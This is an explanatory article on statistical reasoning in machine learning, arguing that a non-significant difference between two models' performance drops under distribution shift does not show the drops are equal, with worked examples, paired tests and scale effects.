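# Why a non-significant test does not show that two models degrade equally under distribution shift

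## The claim that a performance drop is shared

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is tested or used on. A new camera, a new hospital, a later year or a different way of labelling can cause one. Models usually make more mistakes after a shift, so anyone who plans to use one in a new setting has reason to ask how much worse it will do.

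A neural network can score a photograph of the back of the eye for signs of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve and can cause permanent blindness. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five standard image networks on each of three public photograph collections separately. They tested every network on images held back from its own collection and on all the images in the other two. They measured the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average AUC was 0.913 on images from a network's own collection and 0.702 on the others. One collection, from an eye centre in Valencia, has strongly saturated orange-red images, while another, from three Spanish hospitals, has darker and redder ones. Each of the five networks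 trained on the Valencia images labelled at least three quarters of the healthy eyes in the darker collection as glaucoma.

The held-back images form an original test set, meaning test data from the same source as the training data. The other collections are shifted test sets, whose data come from a different source or from different conditions. A model's drop is its score on the original test set minus its score on the shifted one, and the average drop here is 0.211. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which presents 15 prediction tasks on tables of records, calls the drop a "shift gap". A drop is negative when the model scores higher on the shifted test set. This happened in 6 of Rahman and colleagues' 90 combinations of network, training run (one training from one random seed) and pair of collections. In all 6, the network was trained on the collection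 that gave the lowest scores on the original test set.

A drop is hard to interpret on its own. The shifted photographs might be blurrier or have doubtful labels, and then any method would lose points on them. Researchers with a new method therefore also run a baseline, an established method used for comparison, on the same two test sets. They then need to know the difference in drops, which is the new method's drop minus the baseline's and is positive when the new method loses more.

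### The argument in five steps

The trouble starts when a new method has a visible drop and its authors want to explain it. One line of reasoning, in the authors' own voice, goes like this:

1. Our method's performance drops under distribution shift.
2. The baseline's performance drops too.
3. The two drops do not differ significantly.
4. So the two drops are equal.
5. So our method does not cause the drop.

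Steps 1 and 2 are measurements. Step 3 is the result of a statistical test, meaning that if the true drops were equal, chance could fairly easily produce a gap as large as the one observed. Step 4 does not follow, because the same data may fit a large true gap as well as they fit no gap. Even if step 4 were sound, it would not be enough to establish step 5, because two methods can lose the same number of points for different reasons.

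A paper may compress this whole argument into half a sentence, such as "the baseline degrades similarly (no significant difference), which points to the difficulty of the new data". The word "similarly" expresses step 4, and a reader can easily miss that it is an inference.

### The statistics behind step 3

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, gets 58 heads and wonders whether the coin is fair.

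The null hypothesis is the statement that a researcher sets up a test to reject, usually that there is no difference. For the coin, it is that heads and tails are equally likely. For two classifiers on one test set, it is that they have the same error rate (Williams, 2026, *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*). For the five-step argument, it is that the new method and the baseline have the same performance drop.

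The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the null hypothesis were true. The American Statistical Association gives an informal version of this definition in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). For example, 100 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as lopsided as 58 to 42, in either direction, about 13% of the time, so a 58 to 42 split has p = 0.13. This calculation also assumes that the tosses are independent. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests all such assumptions at once, including the null hypothesis.

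Researchers compare the p-value with a threshold, usually 0.05, that they should fix in advance. If the p-value is at or below the threshold, they call the result significant and reject the null hypothesis. If it is above, they call the result non-significant, as with 0.13. The 0.05 threshold is a convention. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), Ronald Fisher, the statistician most closely associated with the p-value, first proposed the threshold as a guide to which results deserved further attention. Wasserstein and Lazar open with the statistician George Cobb's account, in which colleges teach 0.05 because scientists and journal editors use it, and people use it because colleges taught it to them.

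Any threshold allows two kinds of error. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, such as declaring a fair coin biased, and the 0.05 threshold limits the long-run rate of these errors to at most 5%. A type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis. If the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads, a test on 100 tosses would still give a non-significant result about 54% of the time. The 0.05 threshold does not limit the rate of type II errors, and a type II error in comparing two drops leads an author from step 3 to a false step 4.

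The standard error is roughly how far an estimate would typically fall from the true value if you repeated the same data collection many times. For the share of heads in 100 coin tosses, it is about 5 percentage points. Halving it takes 400 tosses in total, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

A 95% confidence interval contains the values that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. It usually extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. For 58 heads in 100 flips, that is roughly 48% to 68%, a range that includes both a fair coin and one that lands heads two times in three. As Greenland and colleagues explain, the 95% refers to how often intervals computed this way contain the true value over many valid uses.

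### Why authors reason this way

One reason for this claim is that people often read "non-significant" as "no effect". Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret these statistics. In work with Australian university students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean that there was no effect when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw confidence intervals. Machine-learning researchers may not do much better. Of five papers that Williams reviewed for a leading conference, only one had a satisfactory comparison of models, though the sample is tiny and Williams does not report which mistakes the other four contained.

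Authors also have a motive. An unexplained drop weakens the case for a new method, and the wish to separate the method from the drop is easy to find in print. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* concerns a network that found none of the diabetic retinopathy cases in a set of outside photographs. The researchers put this down to a shift in the data "rather than a simple model failure". They had direct grounds: the network had classified every retinopathy image from its own data correctly, and a colour correction of the outside images brought back part of the performance. (One may still wonder whether a network that a colour cast can throw off this badly has not failed too.)

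Similarly, *Iterative Collaborative Source-free Adaptation for Unseen Face Forgery Detection* (2026) presents a method for adapting detectors of faked faces to new kinds of forgery. On three kinds, the combined detector did slightly worse after adaptation than before. The researchers wrote that this "does not stem from a collapse of our adaptation method itself", and noted that the average score of the five component models had risen. In both cases the researchers had to examine their own system to explain the drop. Researchers can offer the same reassurance with much less work by pointing to a baseline that also drops.

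Some of the pressure comes from peer review. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes a checklist for authors to reflect on the factors that influence performance, and it states that reviewers will be told not to penalize honesty about limitations. This assurance suggests that authors expect to be penalized for such honesty.

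The claim that a performance drop is shared is often plausible. Every architecture in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did well on X-rays from its own training collection and markedly worse on X-rays from elsewhere. With one training collection and two outside ones, every architecture lost more than 0.5 on a score that reflects how many flagged patients really have the condition. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) reports results for three very different algorithms trained on one hospital's patients and tested on another's. Across pairs of hospitals, the changes in AUC correlated at 0.76 between a logistic regression and a set of decision trees, and at 0.47 between the trees and a recurrent neural network. So a shift that hurts one algorithm tends to hurt the others. These correlations don't show that the losses are equal, because two models'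 losses would correlate perfectly even if one always lost exactly twice as much as the other.

The choice of benchmark may already guarantee step 2, that the baseline drops too. TableShift selected datasets on which strong, carefully tuned baselines already had a statistically significant drop. That is a sensible way to build a benchmark for distribution shift, but it means the baseline's drop on those tasks was established before anyone tried the new method, so it provides no information about that method.

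Some studies do not go on to step 4. The average drops of the five glaucoma networks ran from 0.179 to 0.238, and no two differed significantly (the smallest p-value was 0.055). Rahman and colleagues had only three training runs per network and warned that their tests had low power, meaning little chance of detecting a difference that exists. They concluded only that "no architecture escaped the drop". *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators*, a study of breast-tissue images, reports that two ways of training a cancer classifier lost 0.107 and 0.080 AUC at an unfamiliar institution, where the test set came from 22 patients. The researchers judged that the data could not resolve the difference between the drops and made no claim about it.

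### What a reader may do with it

Someone who believes that two models degrade equally under shift will probably pick the one with the better score on the original test set. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake and genuine news, shows how this can go wrong. The compact language model DistilBERT matched or beat a simple linear model on articles like the training data and on later ones, but its performance fell substantially more when the topics changed. A newsroom that had assumed a shared drop would have chosen DistilBERT and had the larger drop in performance.

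Accepting step 5 does harm more slowly. Developers who blame the data have no reason to look for a fault in their method, so they may spend money on collecting more data and leave the fault in place. Other researchers who build on the method then inherit it.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a team trains one model with its new method and one with a baseline method, then tests both on an original test set and a shifted test set of 500 items each. Each model gets each item right or wrong, so the two models have four possible joint outcomes per item. Williams uses the counts of these four outcomes to compare two classifiers.

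| | Both right | Only new method right | Only baseline right | Both wrong | New method's score | Baseline's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 430 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 92% | 90% |
| Shifted test set | 360 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 80% | 82% |
| Drop | | | | | 12 points | 8 points |

Each score is the sum of two counts divided by 500. For the new method on the original test set, that is (430 + 30) / 500 = 92%. The difference in drops is 12 − 8 = 4 points. Unlike the percentages, the counts also show that exactly one of the two models is correct on 50 items of the original test set and 90 items of the shifted one.

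The new method leads by two points before the shift and trails by two points after it. If a test of the 4-point difference between their drops came out non-significant, the team could use the five steps to write that both methods degrade equally and that the shifted data caused the drops. A hospital choosing between the two would then take the new method for its 92%.

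## What a p-value above 0.05 shows

In the invented example, the new method scores 80% on the shifted test set and the baseline scores 82%. Testing this difference is simpler than testing the difference in drops, which also involves the original test set, but a non-significant result means the same thing in both tests.

The comparison depends only on the 90 items where exactly one model is right: the new method on 40 and the baseline on 50. The other 410 items favour neither. If the two models had the same true accuracy, each of the 90 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. In 90 tosses, the gap between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5. The observed gap of 10 is 1.05 times that, and chance alone produces a gap at least this large about 29% of the time. So p = 0.29, which is non-significant. (Statisticians call this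 McNemar's test. An exact count of the coin-toss outcomes gives 0.34 instead, which changes nothing here.)

The calculation assumed equal accuracy, and its result shows that equal models could easily produce data like these. Unequal models could too, so the result does not show that the models are equal. A researcher can check this by rerunning the test with other true differences as the null hypothesis, using the observed difference of −2 points and its standard error of about 1.9 points (9.5 / 500).

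| Assumed true difference, new method minus baseline | p-value |
|---|---|
| +2 points | 0.035 |
| +1 point | 0.11 |
| 0 (equal accuracy) | 0.29 |
| −2 points | 1.00 |
| −4 points | 0.29 |
| −5 points | 0.11 |
| −6 points | 0.035 |

The new method scored 2 points below the baseline, and the test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.29. The hypothesis that the new method is 4 points worse has the same p-value, because −2 lies halfway between 0 and −4. The result therefore supports equal accuracy no more than it supports a 4-point deficit, and a 2-point deficit fits the data best. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5.7 to +1.7 points. At the lower end, the new method would make 57 more mistakes than the baseline per thousand images.

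### The warning in medicine

Doctors face the same problem when they compare two treatments. In the *British Medical Journal* note *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. The word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show that there is one.

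One of their examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection that closes off bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With that sample, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile was real. A test at the 0.05 level has about the same chance when there is no difference, so the trial was very likely to be non-significant in either case. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

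Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials from 1978 and 1979 with p-values above 0.1, most of which had too few patients. Even if one treatment had been 50% more effective than the other, only 30% of the trials would have had at least a 90% chance of detecting it. A similar sample from 1988 was no better.

Their other main example concerns drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only 5 of 24 trials had found a significant effect, but when researchers combined the trials, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, a highly significant result. Doctors had been slow to recognise the value of streptokinase because most of the individual trials were non-significant.

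Several non-significant results can be significant when combined. Suppose a team compares a new method with a baseline on four shifted test sets of different items, and on each set only the new method is right on 40 items and only the baseline is right on 50. Each result has p = 0.29, and a paper could present the four results as consistent evidence that the models hold up equally well. Pooled, the counts are 160 against 200, and p = 0.035. Greenland and colleagues give a similar example, in which five studies with p = 0.10 each combine to give p = 0.01.

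Altman and Bland advised readers who hear that there is "no evidence" of an effect to ask whether any data exist. If they do, readers should look for an estimate of the effect's size as well as a p-value.

### Fisher, Neyman and "accepting" a null hypothesis

In 1935, the fisheries scientist Hugo Buchanan-Wollaston complained in a letter to *Nature* that many British researchers used one test both to disprove a hypothesis and to prove its opposite. He argued that for a large range of results, a researcher can do neither and must reserve judgment. Fisher agreed, replying that significance tests can reject hypotheses but are "never capable of establishing them as certainly true". Karl Pearson replied with an example from his own work, in which a test needed more than 100 observations to tell whether data came from a bell-shaped distribution or a flat one. A researcher with 30 observations could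 therefore "confirm" both shapes. The replies appear in *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests* (Inman, 1994).

Fisher went further and dismissed the idea of a type II error. He thought only people who misunderstood significance tests made such errors, since anyone who understood the tests would never accept a null hypothesis.

Jerzy Neyman, who had developed the theory of these errors with Egon Pearson, disagreed. For Neyman, accepting a hypothesis meant acting as if it were true, without necessarily believing it. Researchers often have to act on non-significant results, so they need to know how often doing so will mislead them. In *Neyman: Distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance*, Mayo (2019) quotes a 1955 paper in which Neyman wrote that when a test has very little chance of detecting a real discrepancy, its failure to reject the null hypothesis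 is not "anything like a confirmation" of it. He added that the situation would be radically different if the test's power were above, say, 0.95. A non-significant result can therefore be evidence against a difference that matters if the test had enough data to detect one reliably.

Fisher and Neyman agreed that a non-significant result proves nothing by itself, but in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956), Neyman accused Fisher of having ignored this in practice. He was objecting to advice that Fisher and his colleagues had given on field trials that varied two fertilisers at once, such as nitrogen and phosphate. Two fertilisers interact if the effect of one depends on how much of the other is present. The advice was to test for an interaction and, if it was not significant, to analyse the trial as if there were none. Neyman had shown in 1935 that in trials with only three replications,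 following this advice could produce misleading results at a rate far above the significance level.

The agricultural dispute applies directly to distribution shift, because a difference in drops is an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing the test data depends on the method. An author who finds no significant difference between two drops and then treats them as equal is following the advice that Neyman criticised.

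### How common the misreading is

In *A review of high impact journals*, Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) examined 50 trials published between 2017 and 2020 in four leading medical journals. The main result of every trial was non-significant. The reviewers classified what each abstract concluded:

| Conclusion of the abstract | Trials |
|---|---|
| No difference between the treatments | 28 |
| Emphasis on the lack of statistical significance, with no further interpretation | 19 |
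| One treatment is better | 2 |
| The result is uncertain | 1 |

One trial compared a procedure that opens narrowed heart arteries with a placebo procedure in 230 patients. Patients who had the real procedure could exercise 16.6 seconds longer, with a 95% interval from 8.9 seconds shorter to 42 seconds longer. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 30 seconds, which lies well inside that interval, but they concluded in the abstract that the procedure did not increase exercise time by more than a placebo.

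The review's authors acknowledge that they did not check whether each trial's interval excluded every difference large enough to matter, so some of the 28 abstracts may have been right. They also read only abstracts, which have little room for nuance. Fitzgerald (2024) did make such a check in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, by reproducing the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from top economics journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed lenient equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out differences large enough to matter. So the data did not justify a large share of those claims, though they did justify many others.

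Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, writes that around half of research papers across science wrongly report non-significant results as showing no effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "non-significant" results* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), call this misreading one of the most widespread in the scientific literature. The University of Oxford's announcement of their paper puts the figure at about 50% of papers and conference presentations. Halsey and the university both take their figure from other sources, possibly the same one, so it is a rough guide. Tomek and colleagues stress that a test can be non-significant either because there is no meaningful difference or because the sample is too small or noisy to detect one reliably.

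### "But the p-value was very large"

Even a p-value much larger than 0.29, such as 0.9, does not show that the models degrade equally. For a given number of items and disagreements, a larger p-value does mean a smaller observed gap, but the p-value also depends on the amount of data. Suppose the shifted test set had only 50 items and the models disagreed on 10, with each model right on 5 of them. The observed gap would be zero and p would be 1, the largest value possible, but the 95% interval for the gap would still run from about −12 to +12 points. Greenland and colleagues warn that even at p = 1, many other hypotheses fit the data well.

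A large p-value can also come with a narrow interval. Hemming and colleagues mention a large trial of blood plasma from recovered Covid-19 patients, in which the ratio of survival rates was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.07 and p = 0.95. The interval rules out a large effect in either direction. The p-value does not, because it could be just as high in a trial too small to rule out anything. A later analysis put the probability of at least some benefit at 64%. That is weak support for a benefit, since 50% would mean no information about the direction of the effect, but it does not prove that the plasma did nothing.

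### "We only wrote 'no significant difference'"

An author can also point out that the paper only reported a non-significant difference and never claimed the drops were equal. Statisticians disagree about this wording. Halsey calls it the only safe way to report a high p-value because it adds no interpretation. Hemming and colleagues describe it as technically correct but arguably uninformative, and *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* recommends avoiding it because it keeps attention on whether p is above or below 0.05. That paper also rejects the phrase "no evidence of treatment differences". Unless the observed gap is exactly zero, a non-significant result is weak evidence of a difference, so several such results can add up to a significant one.

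"No significant difference" is accurate but carries little information. In the invented example, it would be true whether the new method was really 5 points worse or 1 point better. Readers may also take "significant" to mean "important", and Hemming and colleagues found that abstracts almost never made clear which meaning the authors intended. "The new method scored 2 points lower (95% interval −5.7 to +1.7)" is about as long and avoids both problems.

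An author who reports only that the two models' drops in performance did not differ significantly has claimed nothing false. But concluding from this that the new data must have caused the drops assumes that the drops are equal.

### When a tiny difference is significant

The opposite mistake is to treat every significant difference as important. Greenland and colleagues note that in a large study, very minor effects can be significant. Suppose that on a shifted test set of 500,000 items, only the new method was right on 44,500 and only the baseline was right on 45,500. The new method's score would be 0.2 points lower, with p < 0.001 and a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.3 points. A paper could truthfully report that the new method does significantly worse under shift, but whether 0.2 points matters depends on the use. It might be irrelevant for sorting holiday photographs but serious for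 screening half a million patients, where it would mean 1,000 more errors. Altman and Bland thought this mistake a much smaller problem in medicine than misreading non-significant results, but machine-learning test sets can be far larger than clinical trials.

A non-significant result often means that the test set was too small to reveal a difference. Two models trained by different methods are unlikely to have exactly the same accuracy, or exactly the same drop, so almost any comparison between them would become significant with enough test items. Karl Pearson made a similar point in 1935, remarking that he had "never found a normal curve fit anything" when there were enough observations. A more useful question is how large the difference could be.

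## Measuring the difference between two drops

In the invented example, the new method loses 12 points under shift and the baseline loses 8, so the estimated difference between the drops is 4 points. To show how large the true difference could be, an author has to report the standard error of that estimate. Papers often report other tests instead, which can make two drops look different when the data do not show a difference, or alike when they differ.

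### Testing each drop separately

With 500 items in each test set, each model's drop is significant (p < 0.001). Both models almost certainly get worse, but one may get worse by much more than the other.

With smaller test sets, the same approach can suggest a difference between the models that the data do not support. Suppose each test set had 100 items and every percentage stayed the same. The new method's 12-point drop would have p = 0.01, and the baseline's 8-point drop would have p = 0.10. An author could truthfully write that the shift significantly hurt the new method but not the baseline, and readers would conclude that the baseline is more robust. But a direct test of the 4-point difference between the drops would give p = 0.45.

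Gelman and Stern (2006) titled their article on this mistake "The difference between 'significant' and 'not significant' is not itself statistically significant". Gelman's blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* gives an example. One experiment has an estimated effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, so p = 0.012. Another has an estimate of 10 with the same standard error, which is clearly non-significant. The difference between the estimates is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1. It is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, so the experiments give little reason to think that the effects differ.

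The post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) argues that a common example of this problem, two p-values just above and just below the threshold, greatly understates it. A p-value of 0.005 looks like strong evidence and a p-value of 0.2 looks like none, but the estimates behind them are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they come from two experiments of the same design, the gap between them is about 1.1 times its own standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

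The mistake also appears in the news. *Homosexuality and the number of older brothers and sisters* (2006) discusses reports that a man's likelihood of being homosexual was linked to his number of older brothers but not to his number of older sisters. A researcher would have to test the difference between the two links to conclude that brothers matter more than sisters.

Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, counted how often neuroscientists claim that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. They read 513 articles in five leading journals and found 157 in which researchers might have been tempted to make this mistake. In 78 of these, the researchers correctly tested the difference between the effects. In the other 79, they made the mistake at least once. A further 120 articles on cellular and molecular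 neuroscience included at least 25 with the mistake and none with the correct test.

They were convinced that the missing test would have been significant in about a third of the 79 articles. In the rest, the non-significant effect pointed the same way as the significant one, and the articles gave too little information to tell whether the test would have been significant.

One of their typical cases closely resembles distribution shift. Researchers give a drug to one group of mice and a placebo to another, then compare the groups' behaviour only after the treatment, perhaps because the groups did not differ reliably before it. Machine-learning researchers do the same if they compare two models only on the shifted test set because the models scored about the same on the original one. In both cases, the researchers should compare the two changes, either in the groups' behaviour from before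 to after treatment or in the models' scores from the original to the shifted test set.

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues wrote about researchers who claim a difference without testing it, whereas the conclusion of the five-step argument is that there is none. The same calculation is missing in both cases. Anyone who says that a drop is or is not specific to a method has to compare it directly with another method's drop.

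### Gaps in opposite directions

Testing the models separately on each test set can also hide a difference between their drops. In the invented example, the new method leads by 2 points on the original test set (p = 0.16) and trails by 2 points on the shifted one (p = 0.29), so it lost 4 points more than the baseline. An author might still conclude that the models degrade equally because they do not differ significantly on either test set.

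As *Statistical paradoxes and omnibus tests* explains, two differences with opposite signs can each be small while the difference between them is large. If each test set had 800 items and every percentage stayed the same, the gaps between the models would not be significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.18), but the difference in drops would be (p = 0.03).

### The formula and its standard error

In terms of the four scores, the 4-point difference in drops is:

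*(new method's original score − new method's shifted score) − (baseline's original score − baseline's shifted score)*

The same four scores in a different order give the same result:

*(new method's lead on the original test set) − (new method's lead on the shifted test set)*

This is 2 − (−2) = 4 points. The reordering is useful because both models answered the same items, so an author can compute each lead item by item.

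The simplest way to compute the standard error of the difference is to treat the four scores as independent. The squared standard error of each score is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of items.

| Score | Squared standard error (squared points) |
|---|---|
| New method, original test set: 92% | 1.47 |
| Baseline, original test set: 90% | 1.80 |
| New method, shifted test set: 80% | 3.20 |
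| Baseline, shifted test set: 82% | 2.95 |
| Sum | 9.42 |

The square root of the sum is about 3.1 points. The 4-point difference is 1.3 times this, so p = 0.19.

The four scores are not independent, however. Some items are hard for any model, such as blurred or mislabeled photographs. The two models are both wrong on 20 items of the original test set and 50 of the shifted one, compared with about 4 and 18 if their mistakes were unrelated. When both models fail on the same items, those items lower both scores and leave the gap between them unchanged. Williams gives this as the reason for paired comparisons, which remove the variation caused by differences in item difficulty.

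For a paired comparison, an author gives each item a value of +1 if only the new method is right, −1 if only the baseline is right and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the new method's lead. Their variance is the share of items on which the models disagree, minus the square of the lead:

- On the original test set, the models disagree on 50 of 500 items, so the variance is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996. Dividing by 500 gives a squared standard error of 1.99 squared points.
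- On the shifted test set, they disagree on 90 items, so the variance is 0.18 − 0.02² = 0.1796 and the squared standard error is 3.59 squared points.

The two test sets contain different items, so their squared standard errors add up to 5.58. The square root is about 2.4 points.

| Analysis | Difference in drops | Standard error | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | +4 points | 3.1 points | 0.19 | −2 to +10 points |
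| Paired | +4 points | 2.4 points | 0.09 | −0.6 to +8.6 points |

In this example, pairing narrows the interval as much as collecting about 70% more test items would. The result is still non-significant, so the team could write that the drops "do not differ significantly". But if the baseline's drop is 8 points, then at the upper end of the paired interval the new method loses about twice as much as the baseline. A later section on power covers how many items the team would need to rule that out.

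A non-significant result is easier to get from the unpaired analysis, so an author who wants the drops to look equal has a reason to prefer it. Readers who have only the four published percentages have to use the unpaired analysis, because they can't tell from the percentages how often the models fail on the same items. Authors can let readers run a paired analysis by publishing each model's result on every item.

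Both standard errors describe only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. They treat the two trained models as fixed, although another training run of either method might have given a different drop.

The same approach works for scores other than the share of correct answers. If each item has a graded score, Williams recommends a paired *t*-test, which uses the item-by-item differences. Some scores, such as the AUC, exist only for a whole test set. For these, an author can use the bootstrap, which Williams lists as one way to compare two AUCs. Each repetition draws 500 items at random from each test set, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the difference in drops from both models' predictions on those items. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval for the difference in drops.

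Researchers sometimes create a shift by altering the original images, for instance by adding artificial fog. Each original image then has a shifted copy, so the two test sets are related and the squared standard errors of the two leads do not simply add up. An author should instead compute the difference in drops for each image, using both models' answers to the original and the copy, and average the results.

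### McNemar's test and degraded language models

For a single test set, the paired calculation is essentially McNemar's test, which gave p = 0.29 for the shifted test set in the previous section. The test assumes the models are equally accurate, so the lead is zero and the variance is the share of items on which they disagree. Quinn McNemar published it in 1947 because researchers were comparing percentages from the same people as if they came from separate samples.

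Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use the test on language models. Companies make these models cheaper to run by storing their numbers less precisely, and need to know whether this makes the answers worse. The researchers gave 25,282 benchmark questions to several versions of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. Their test is one-sided, meaning it detects only a decline.

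The original model answered 42.43% of the questions correctly. A version that stored some intermediate results in 8 bits scored 0.79 points lower, with a standard error of 0.19 points and p = 0.00002. An unpaired analysis, which treats the two scores as independent, would have given a standard error of about 0.44 points and a p-value of about 0.04. The researchers estimate that an unpaired analysis typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 when the models score about 50% and disagree on about 10% of the questions. A real decline would then often fail to reach statistical significance.

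The study also shows that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of harm, because it doesn't distinguish changes for the worse from changes for the better. Another compressed version got 8.7% of the questions right where the original got them wrong, or the reverse, but its overall score was almost unchanged because the changes went both ways about equally often. The version that declined by 0.79 points disagreed with the original on 9.0%. Even running the same model twice changed the result on 1.3% of the questions, because of tiny rounding errors.

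Kübler and colleagues used one set of questions to test whether one model was worse than another. Comparing drops requires two test sets, so an author has to estimate one model's lead over the other on each set and subtract one lead from the other. This matters for their recommendation to discard questions on which models rarely change their result. In a benchmark of 12,032 questions, they found 5,604 that the original model always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly in ten slightly randomised runs. Leaving these out removes almost half the questions but few of the informative ones.

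Discarding items distorts a difference in drops, however. Suppose the team in the invented example kept only the items on which its models disagree. The new method's lead would become 10 out of 50 items, or +20 points, on the original test set and −10 out of 90, or −11 points, on the shifted one. The difference would grow from 4 points to 31, and the two leads would no longer be comparable, because the team would have discarded 450 items from one test set and 410 from the other.

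### Equal drops on one scale

The drops so far are in percentage points, but there are other ways to measure them, and two drops that are equal by one measure are usually unequal by another. If Model A falls from 95% to 85% accuracy and Model B from 80% to 70%, both lose 10 points, but A's error rate triples while B's rises by half.

| Measure of the loss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 10 | 10 |
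| Share of original accuracy kept | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| Growth in errors | 3 times (5% to 15%) | 1.5 times (20% to 30%) |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.21 | 0.54 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 95% accuracy, Model A has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so its log-odds are 2.94. At 85%, the ratio is 5.7 and the log-odds are 1.73, a drop of 1.21. Log-odds stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

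Both models lose the same number of percentage points of accuracy. Model A keeps a slightly larger share of its original accuracy, but its error rate grows by a far larger factor and its log-odds of being correct fall far more.

The choice of scale can determine whether a difference is significant. If each test set has 500 items, an unpaired test gives p = 1 for the difference in points, because the observed difference is exactly zero, and p = 0.02 for the difference in log-odds on the same data. An author who has not fixed the scale in advance can report either result.

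Real benchmarks show the same reversal. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict where road users will move. One of its shifts uses crowded scenes with the road users who did not affect the self-driving car removed. The error is the distance from the true end point to the closest of six predicted ones. A deliberately crude model, which had no map and no information about other road users, had an error of 11.4 metres on ordinary scenes and 12.8 metres on the shifted ones. Wayformer, a far better model, had errors of 2.4 and 2.9 metres. The crude model's error grew by 1.4 metres, or 12%, and Wayformer's by 0.5 metres, or 21%, so Wayformer held up better in metres but worse in percentage terms.

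Navarro and colleagues warn that a weak model can degrade little "simply because it had little to lose". A classifier choosing between two equally common answers gets about 50% by guessing, so one that starts at 55% can lose only about 5 points before it does no better than guessing, however poorly it copes with the new data. Navarro and colleagues therefore score each model separately on its quality relative to the crude model and its stability under shift, using ratios for both.

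### Interactions that disappear

Psychologists faced this problem decades ago, when they studied whether some memories fade faster than others. A difference in forgetting rates is an interaction, as is a difference in drops.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people learn something under one of two conditions and try to recall it after 5 or 20 seconds. In one condition, recall is lower from the start and also falls further. This does not show that people forget faster in that condition, because the researcher has measured only the probability of a correct answer, and nobody knows exactly how that relates to the information still in memory. Loftus drew four plausible curves relating the two, in all of which more information meant better recall. Forgetting was faster in the worse condition with two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions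 with another, and slower in the worse condition with the last.

Loftus concluded that if a researcher knows only that more of the hidden quantity produces a higher score, the only interaction that is safe to interpret is a crossover, in which one condition is ahead at one point and behind at another. No change of scale can undo a crossover, because it cannot alter which of two scores is higher. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call interactions that a change of scale can undo "removable". They illustrate this with a 100 km car journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14.

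An interaction can also appear when the scale changes. Wagenmakers and colleagues give an example in which two groups of people lose equal amounts of recall probability over two days, but one group loses more on a plausible scale of information in memory. Likewise, if Models A and B each lose 10 points of accuracy, any nonlinear scale can make their drops unequal.

Few researchers know that a change of scale can remove some interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, a graph of such an interaction, and only 4 recognised the problem. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned it. In the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 significant interactions and classified only 4 as safe from a change of scale. Rohrer and Arslan write in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that rescaling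 is a particular concern for yes-or-no outcomes and for scores with a floor or a ceiling. Accuracy has all of these features, since each answer is right or wrong and the total must lie between 0% and 100%.

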